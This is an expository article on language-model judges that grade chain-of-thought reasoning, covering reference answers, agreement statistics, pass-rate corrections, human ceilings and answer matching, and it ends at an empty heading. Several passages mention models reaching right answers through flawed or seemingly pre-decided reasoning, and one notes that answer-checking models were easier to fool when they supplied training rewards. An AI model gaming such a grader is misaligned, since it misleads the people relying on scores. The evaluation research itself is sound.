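# Grading Open-Ended Chain-of-Thought with Language Models: Reliability, Bias and Task-Specific Rubrics

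## What it takes to grade reasoning written in free text

Large language models usually work through a hard question by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Grading a trace means deciding how good the reasoning is and whether the final answer is right. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used another language model, called a judge, to do this. Judges also grade chat replies, summaries and computer code, but reasoning is one of the harder things to grade because the steps depend on one another and one bad step can undermine everything after it.

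### The trace and its judge

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides step-by-step reasoning into the query, the trace and the answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents that come with the question. The answer may be in a marked box at the end or only in a closing sentence.

Suppose a question asks how much change Ann gets when she pays $20 for 4 pens at $3 each. A reasoning trace contains two steps, 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 8. Both steps are wrong, since 4 × 3 is 12 and 20 − 14 is 6. The final answer, $8, is correct only because the second error cancels the first.

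To mark each step, a grader must first decide where one step ends and the next begins. The usual rule is to split the text at sentence ends or blank lines, so the size of a step depends on the formatting the model learned in training. Some researchers therefore prompt a language model to split the text.

A judge takes these objects and returns a score, normally with a written justification. In symbols:

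J(q, t, a; p, r, y) → (s, e)

Here q is the question, t is the trace and a is the final answer. The prompt p contains the instructions, r is a rubric (a list of criteria with points or levels), and y is a reference answer, an expert's solution that the judge can compare with the trace. The output is a score s and an explanation e. Many set-ups omit r or y, and some omit t, so the judge grades only the final answer.

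*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general form, E ← P(x ⊕ C), in which a model with probability function P produces an evaluation E from the material x and its context C. A language model draws its output from a probability distribution over possible next words, so the same trace may get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. J is therefore not quite a function in the mathematical sense. The sign ⊕ means that x and C are combined, and the text to be graded can come at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the prompt.

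### One answer at a time, or two

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer on its own, either on a scale such as 1 to 10 or with a yes or no. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early systematic comparison of model judges with human voters, notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared. Ten models make 45 pairs per question but need only ten pointwise scores. The paper also notes that pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Gu and colleagues cite work in which model judges agreed with humans more closely on pairwise comparisons than on scores.

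Pairwise grading has another limit when used for reasoning. If both traces contain a fatal error, the judge can still pick a winner, and the result doesn't show that both were unsound. This is acceptable for ranking chatbots but not for checking whether a proof holds.

The other large choice is whether to give the judge a reference solution. Without one, a model may misgrade a problem that it can solve. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, misgraded elementary mathematics that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the wrong solutions in the prompt misled it. With the default prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 test cases. Asking it to solve the problem first, within the same prompt, reduced failures to 6, though it sometimes copied the mistake it was supposed to catch. Having it solve the problem in a separate run and adding that solution to the grading prompt reduced failures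 to 3. The reference was the judge's own work, so the gain came from solving the problem without seeing the answers under review, not from expert knowledge.

Twenty cases is a small sample, and models have since become far better at mathematics. But the gap persisted in medicine, a harder subject. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared automatic scores for medical rationales with experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.27 when the judge had no reference and from 0.68 to 0.87 when it had one (1 would be a perfect linear relationship, 0 none).

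### Why the right answer is not enough

Comparing the final answer with a key is easy, exact and repeatable, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know Ann's change. But it gives the pen trace full marks. It also gives no marks to a trace that calculates 4 × 3 = 12 and then 20 − 12 = 9, even though the method is right and the only error is in the subtraction. And it can't grade answers to a question with no single correct answer, such as whether a hospital should disclose a harmless error.

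Language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. The paper counts a trace as flawed if it falls below 0.8 on its own quality score, and a lower threshold would give smaller percentages.

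Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how such traces go wrong in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Four annotators read the output of a small model trained only to reach correct answers and sorted its lucky solutions into six types. The most common was dividing or transforming without checking that the operation was allowed. The pen trace comes closest to the type they call numerical coincidence, which they illustrate with reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In a "miracle step", the correct result simply appears after confused or disconnected work.

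Mang and colleagues suspected that in these cases the model already had the answer before it wrote the argument. To test this, they made the model answer without reasoning and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most probable outputs. It was for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. The rate was 83% for problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other types of lucky solution. This is consistent with memorisation from the training data, though Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link is a correlation. The pen trace would look the same whether the final 8 was a second slip that happened to cancel the first, or the model had the 8 all along and wrote a sum to go in front of it.

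Larger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, but less often. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had only ever solved them that way, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on unsound reasoning, as did 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't indicate how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to provoke it and the models date from 2025.

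Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy scores don't distinguish correct answers reached through multi-step reasoning from those reached by reproducing a remembered text or following a strong association between words. Someone trying to repair a model therefore can't tell from its score which part to repair. The argument is good for diagnosis but weaker as a claim about what a model can do, since a model that reliably gets new problems right is plainly doing something right, even if its trace is untidy.

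### Why counting shared words does not work

Before language models were used as judges, the standard automatic way to grade free text was to measure its resemblance to a reference. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and word sequences that two texts share. This method can score faulty reasoning above correct reasoning, as the pens example shows. If the reference is 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8, it has ten symbols, counting each number and sign as one. The faulty trace reproduces eight of them, while a correct solution by another route, 20 − 3 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 8, reproduces five.

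*From Issues to Insights* (2026), which generated explanations of software issues, dropped these word-matching metrics because they marked down valid paraphrases and missed the difference between a file limit of "50MB" and one of "500MB". BERTScore, a later metric, compares numerical representations of meaning instead of words. It handles paraphrase better but hardly helps detect false statements. In *MedMeta* (2026), models drew conclusions from medical studies and, in one condition, from negated versions that led to false conclusions. The average BERTScore for o4-mini was 0.835 with the original studies and 0.840 with the negated ones.

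*Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of models on Greek examination questions, also found that BERTScore varied little with the quality of the answers. It gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that the judge scored at 0. BERTScore averages were between 64% and 71% for every model, while the judge's averages included 31% for one model and 84% for another. The judge was slightly lenient, so the spread of its scores is better evidence than the exact figures.

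*BenGER* (2026), however, compared automatic metrics with blind human grades on 45 solutions to German legal problems and found a correlation of 0.70 for BLEU. The correlation is partly due to the human graders using a rubric based on the same reference solution. It also partly reflects length, and controlling for length weakened it without removing it. German legal solutions also follow a fairly fixed form, so a good one may resemble the reference solution in wording. A metric that ranks a batch of such texts tolerably well can still fail on an individual trace where one number is wrong.

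A model judge's advantage over traditional metrics seems to depend a good deal on what it is given. In the medical comparison, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and similar metrics correlated with the experts' judgments at between −0.17 and 0.45, and the judge without a reference did no better. On statistics problems, however, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that no traditional metric came close to the model judges in agreement with human scores.

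Human experts remain the standard for checking other grading methods, but they are expensive and slow, and they disagree with one another. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate machine-learning research, put the cost of its language-model judge at about $66 per submission, well below the cost of an expert's time. Unlike a similarity score, a judge also gives written reasons, which a person can check against the trace. Together, these advantages justify using a judge, but only to the extent that its grades agree with those of experts.

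### History

The first metrics for reasoning traces did not use a prompted language model as the judge. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defined nine types of error, including missing steps, repetition and faulty arithmetic, and used smaller models to compute 18 scores, such as how well each step matched the problem text or how likely two steps were to contradict each other. On school arithmetic problems, its best score had a correlation of 0.638 with the errors that expert annotators had marked, compared with 0.252 for a version of ROUGE. By 2023, general-purpose models could follow criteria written in plain language. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and a criterion, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a score. On news summaries, these scores had a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.165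 for ROUGE. The MT-Bench study, from the same year, used 80 two-turn questions, on which GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 85% of votes without ties, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. Most of this evidence came from summaries and chat replies, and choosing between two chat replies is a much looser judgment than deciding whether a derivation is valid.

From 2025, specialists increasingly supplied the grading criteria. Rubrics are an old tool of educational measurement, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out, but they were now written on a much larger scale. For HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues. PaperBench breaks each replication task into a tree of requirements, and its judge grades each of the lowest-level ones separately.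 *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and shows the judge examples of expert grading so that it starts from professional standards. The survey also describes a newer phase in which models both write and apply the rubrics, with a substantial loss of quality in some studies.

### What depends on the grades

Benchmarks such as PaperBench and *Xpertbench* rank AI systems by a judge's scores, so errors in the judge's scores can distort the published ranking. In training, the score can serve as the model's reward. When Mang and colleagues rewarded a small model for rubric scores instead of correct answers alone, its miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. In education, a judge can mark a student's working as well as the result, and the working is where a teacher would look for the misunderstanding. For oversight, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*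 (2025) used a judge to score whether a human could read a model's trace and whether the trace covered the reasoning needed for the answer.

These uses do not all require the same qualities in a judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measured how accurate judges' verdicts were and how much the judges improved the systems they guided, in training and in choosing among candidate answers. It found that a change to the grading procedure could affect a judge's accuracy differently from its usefulness to those systems.

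## How agreement between a judge and human graders is measured

The usual way to check a judge is to have it grade traces that a human expert has already graded, then compare the two sets of grades. For example, the expert and the judge might each mark the same 100 traces as pass or fail.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 14 | 6 | 20 |
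| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 82 of the 100 traces, but the judge passed 14 of the 20 that the expert failed. This judge would be of little use for catching bad reasoning, which the 82% agreement rate doesn't show.

### Pass or fail: exact match, kappa and macro-F1

Exact match, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which both graders give the same label. It depends heavily on the mix of good and bad traces. Because 80 of these 100 traces are good, a judge that passed every trace without reading it would score 80%.

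Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. The expert passes 80% of the traces and the judge passes 90%. Graders who assigned labels at random at those rates would both pass 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the traces and both fail 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, so pₑ is 74%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0. Kappa is often much lower than raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

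Kappa doesn't show whether the judge tends to pass bad traces or fail good ones. The formula treats the two graders alike, so kappa would still be 0.31 if the judge's and the expert's grades were swapped. The judge would then have passed 4 of 10 bad traces, and most of its errors would be the 14 good traces it failed.

Kappa is also unstable when nearly every item gets the same label, because chance agreement is then so high that a few items can change the result sharply. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, two sets of scores for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa on lopsided data and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two alternatives that estimate chance agreement differently. On the 100 traces, PABAK is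 0.64 and AC1 is 0.76.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem, choosing kappa because its labels were likely to be lopsided. For grading reasoning, kappa's severity seems the smaller problem, since 0.76 is too high a score for a judge that misses 70% of the bad traces. An average kappa can still hide wide variation. In the clinical safety study, the average was 0.66, but the values for individual judges and criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

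Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. For "fail", precision is the share of the judge's fails that the expert also failed (6 of 10), and recall is the share of the expert's fails that the judge also failed (6 of 20), so F1 is 0.40. The F1 for "pass" is 0.89, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.65. The average alone doesn't show how low the F1 for "fail" is. Macro-F1 also doesn't correct for chance, so the judge that passes everything gets 0.44.

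### Grades on a scale

When grades run from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 4 and 5 matters less than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa therefore weights each disagreement by the distance between the two grades. Quadratic weights use the squared distance, so a four-level disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-level disagreement. Kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

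In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scored 135 examples on a five-level scale. It matched the combined grade of five experts exactly on only 66.7% of them, but was more than one level off on just two. The quadratic-weighted kappa was still 0.84 because it gives little weight to one-level errors. That is a fair summary if the scores are used to rank answers. One-level errors matter more if a pass mark lies between two adjacent levels, because they can change whether an answer passes.

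Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the judge's scores and the human scores. It does not correct for chance agreement, and its size depends on the scale, so an error of 1 is serious on a five-point scale but trivial on a hundred-point one. It also ignores the direction of the errors. A judge that scores every trace one point too high has the same mean squared error as one that is a point too high on half the traces and a point too low on the rest, though subtracting one point would make the first judge's scores match the human scores exactly. Correlation, by contrast, ignores a constant shift, so a judge can correlate perfectly with the human graders while being far too lenient.

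The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the traces, rather than from noise or differences between graders. In its "absolute agreement" form, it falls when one grader is consistently more lenient than another. It will also be low when all the traces are about equally good, even if the graders barely differ.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found intraclass correlations between judges and humans of 0.12 for deference and 0.51 for guardedness, on 300 replies selected to widen the range of scores. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. Judges like these might therefore rank 25 models reasonably well but be of little use for marking one student's working.

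### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Benchmarks often report the share of answers that the judge passes. If the error rates of the judge are known, it is possible to estimate the share that the expert would have passed. Sensitivity is the share of good traces that the judge passes, here 76 of 80, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad traces that it fails, 6 of 20, or 0.30. The judge's passes consist of the good traces it recognises and the bad ones it lets through:

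observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out its statistical behaviour.

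With the error rates from the table, an observed pass rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of 80%, and an observed 94% corresponds to 96%. An observed gap of 4 points between two systems is therefore a true gap of 16 points. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 0.25 here, so it multiplies every difference by four.

The correction also amplifies errors. The specificity of 0.30 comes from 20 bad traces, of which the judge caught 6. If it had caught 4, the corrected rate for the first system would be 67%, and if it had caught 8, the rate would be 86%. In an extreme case, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels from which to estimate specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

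The same study shows that an accurate overall rate doesn't mean the individual grades are accurate. Its judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which largely cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points.

### When the judge errs differently on different systems

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every system. Suppose the second system, whose observed pass rate is 94%, writes more persuasively, so the judge catches only 10% of its bad traces instead of 30%. Its true pass rate is then (0.94 + 0.10 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.10 − 1), or 80%, the same as the first system's. Applying the first system's error rates to both would wrongly put the second system 16 points ahead.

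*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem with formulas, simulations and real data. For the real data, two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response, had judges decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, and treated the answer key as the truth.

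In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. This correction made the wrong result much worse, yet the result still looked certain. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

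In mathematics, which was expected to be the easy case, the shared correction turned a true gap of 0.3 points into one of 9 points in the wrong direction. This happened even though the J values were closer together and the difference between them was within sampling error.

Another estimator, PPI++, did better. It starts from the pass rate in a sample that humans have labelled, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. The fraction is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a bad judge distorts the estimate less. In biology, PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points. The method requires a separate set of human labels for every model.

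The answer key is an imperfect ground truth for this experiment. A judge that sees only the reasoning should fail a trace that reaches the correct letter by luck, but the comparison counts that as an error. The judge passed 75% of Gemma's correct biology answers and 99% of Qwen's, and some of that difference may come from correctly failing lucky answers. The statistical point still holds, because it applies to unequal error rates from any source.

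Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, before correcting anything. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds a simple check, counting how many labels would have to change for a difference to vanish. In one of its comparisons, 7 changes among 600 labels were enough, while another needed 50.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

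Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. All the tasks were pairwise. MT-Bench labels record people's preferences between chat replies, JudgeBench labels record which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

| Benchmark | Items | Exact match | Kappa | Average gap |
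|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

The headline finding is that exact match exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge on MT-Bench. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can't account for the whole gap. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second better, tie), which the paper describes as balanced, so chance agreement is about a third. With 85% agreement, kappa would then be about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Chance correction alone would produce 0.48 only if chance agreement were 71%.

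The treatment of ties probably accounts for the rest. Exact match excludes every comparison that the humans called a tie, whereas kappa seems to be calculated from all 2,391 comparisons. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65% with ties counted. So of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, roughly 20 come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance. On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance correction alone would produce about 9 of the 10 points. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but "34 to 41 points" does not measure how much chance inflates agreement.

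The rankings are a more solid result. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 judges moved by four places or more between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark. Some of this movement is due to close scores, since neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were on average 0.6 points of kappa apart and a tiny difference could change their order. But Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench is low, and could not have been predicted from its MT-Bench score. Agreement with people's preferences among chat replies is weak evidence that a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

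To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's win rate was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Verbosity bias, which they measured as the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict, was below 0.011 for every judge. They used a single set of grading instructions, and they caution against assuming that length no longer affects verdicts in other settings.

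Some judges were highly repeatable but still biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992) and the worst position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same result on every run, so repeating a run can reveal random error but not a consistent preference for one position.

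These figures are for judges with their own reasoning switched off or tightly limited where the provider allowed it. The same models might do better if they could reason before answering.

### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so a kappa of 0.7 may be poor on one task and as good as a human's on another. Agreement among humans serves as the upper limit for the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, measured an average kappa of 0.801 between human graders and counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of that average.

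Agreement between a judge and humans has to be measured in the same way as the agreement among humans it is compared with. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared its judge with six annotators one at a time, for a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators with each other in pairs, for 0.76. Many studies instead compare the judge with the average of a panel, then compare that result with the agreement between individual humans. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) did this with 16 experts and concluded that the judge agreed with expert opinion more consistently than the experts agreed with one another.

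A judge's scores usually correlate more strongly with the average of several experts' scores than with a single expert's, because individual quirks cancel out in the average. Suppose sixteen experts grade the same answers, any two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.40, and their quirks are independent. A seventeenth expert, no better than the others, would have a correlation of about 0.60 with the average of the sixteen. If a judge also had a correlation of 0.60 with that average, comparing it with the 0.40 between experts would make the judge look much better than the experts when it was only as good as one of them.

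*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) avoids the mistake by comparing the judge and one held-out human grader with the same two other graders. Its best judge matched the human level of agreement on task quality but fell well short of it on two more subjective criteria.

High agreement among judges does not show that they agree with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judges agreed with one another more closely than three humans did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for any number of graders, was 0.82 for the judges and 0.69 for the humans. Models with similar training can make the same mistakes, which would raise their alpha.

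### Testing whether a judge can replace a grader

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the like-for-like comparison into a yes-or-no test that needs at least three human graders and about 50 to 100 items.

A researcher can test a judge against, say, three experts who have all graded the same traces. The researcher sets the first expert aside and checks, for each trace, whether the judge's grade or that expert's is closer to the other two experts' grades. A tie counts as a success for both. The judge beats the expert if its share of successes is significantly greater than the expert's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats this with each expert in turn, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half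 of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval (a set of expert ratings of summaries), while almost all passed on four other datasets. When the researchers tested each SummEval criterion separately, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

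Calderon and colleagues prove that the judge that scores best on the test always gives the graders' majority vote, or their mean if the grades are numbers. A judge of reasoning therefore scores lower for noticing an error that most of the graders overlooked. Weak graders also make the test easier to pass, so the agreement among graders has to be reported with the result.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people grade every item. It repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the panel that includes the judge must reach an alpha of at least 0.56, with enough data to rule out chance. About 100 items are often enough.

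Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step before answering, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When agreement among the humans is below an alpha of about 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass, so the researchers advise against using the test below 0.2.

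### How agreement varies by task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels, and tested 11 models on it. The models' agreement with people depended heavily on what they were grading. The researchers measured agreement with kappa for categories and with Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, for graded scores. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, averaged a kappa of 0.28. Its kappa was 0.84 for judging whether an answer followed its instructions, 0.01 for medical safety, and below zero for judging whether chatbot replies were safe. Models sometimes refused to label sensitive material, and the researchers filled those gaps with random labels, which lowered the safety scores.

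Four of the datasets contain reasoning traces written by GPT-3 and graded by people as part of the ROSCOE project. GPT-4o's agreement with those graders varied widely by type of question.

| Traces about | Kappa | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Reading passages with counting and calculation | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.29 | 0.49 |
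| Everyday situations and common sense | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Each number is an average over two criteria, and the two values averaged for the arithmetic kappa were far apart. Still, agreement was highest where a grader can check a step by calculation. On another dataset, where the task is to decide whether an argument in propositional logic is sound, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.42 and Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, had a kappa of 0.02.

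On graded scores, all the models agreed more closely with non-expert graders than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, though they call this speculative. If they are right, a judge validated on non-experts' labels could agree less with experts than the validation results suggest.

The human ceilings may be inflated because they compare single raters with the combined score of all raters, which appears to include the rater's own score. Even if three people scored at random, each would have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of all three. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o's 0.59 was close to the human ceiling of 0.62, but the raters' alpha with one another was only 0.11.

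The models in JUDGE-BENCH are now old, and current ones would surely score higher on much of it, but agreement still depends on the task. Omar and colleagues used models from 2026 as judges. Every judge passed their test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a dataset about loneliness, even though the human graders agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.90.

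## Grading the final answer, with and without the reasoning in view

When a question has a reference answer, the grader has to find the final answer in the response and decide whether it means the same as the reference. A program can usually do both, with a language model as a fallback. When there is no reference, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right, and whether it can see the reasoning trace matters a good deal.

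### Extracting the answer and matching it

Extraction is easy if the model puts its answer in a marked box. Without the box, the program needs a rule, such as taking the last number in the response. If the trace about Ann's pens ends with "Ann gets $8 back from her $20", that rule extracts 20 instead of 8.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure for grading mathematics answers. The grading program parses the text after the reasoning and compares the resulting string with the reference answer. If the strings differ, it checks whether they are mathematically equivalent, so it can recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Before this check, the program also wraps the reference answer in `\boxed{}`, because parsing it without the box can change the expression.

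Hand-written rules of this kind rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematical training sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on one of the harder sets. Rules can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. *TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes of such errors.

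The rule-based checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. A benchmark that relies on rules alone can therefore understate a stronger model's lead.

The problem is worse outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker confirmed only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a model trained to compare answers confirmed 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most trouble. The sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers either checker would accept.

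A common remedy is to run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a judge, since the rules' acceptances are almost always right. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points with this method, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The judge gets the harder cases, because the rules have already accepted the easy matches. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters recovered 59% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, but about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong. Models fine-tuned to compare answers did better, though some were easier to fool when they supplied the reward in training.

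### Grading against a reference

On short factual questions, a judge given the reference answer closely matches a human grader. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which was instructed to focus on the content of the final answer, agreed with people on 98.0% of questions with a single answer and 99.3% of questions with several.

Longer answers leave more room for disagreement. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human graders on questions about statutes, and they agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was stricter. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected. For example, it could fail an answer that was consistent with the reference but less specific. The judge's kappa with the human labels works out to 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two human graders.

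Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave 16 small models the question, the reference and the full trace, and compared their verdicts with a program's. The best, Phi-4, agreed with the program on about 90% of answers when it had to reply in one word and look only at the final answer. The top judges reached 92% to 97% agreement on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Matching a choice to the key requires no common sense, so the judges were probably reconsidering the question instead of comparing answers. Some of the disagreement on mathematics may also come from the program's errors, since rules miss some correct answers.

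*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for wrong ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Ignoring the reference helps when it is wrong, but the grades then depend on the judge's own knowledge, which the reference was meant to replace.

A list of reference answers can also be incomplete. A judge that has only this list gives low scores to correct answers missing from it (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all have the same list.

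A single reference answer can make grading worse when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with one right answer. The question of whether a hospital should disclose a harmless error is more like the summary task, because more than one answer is acceptable.

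### Grading without a reference

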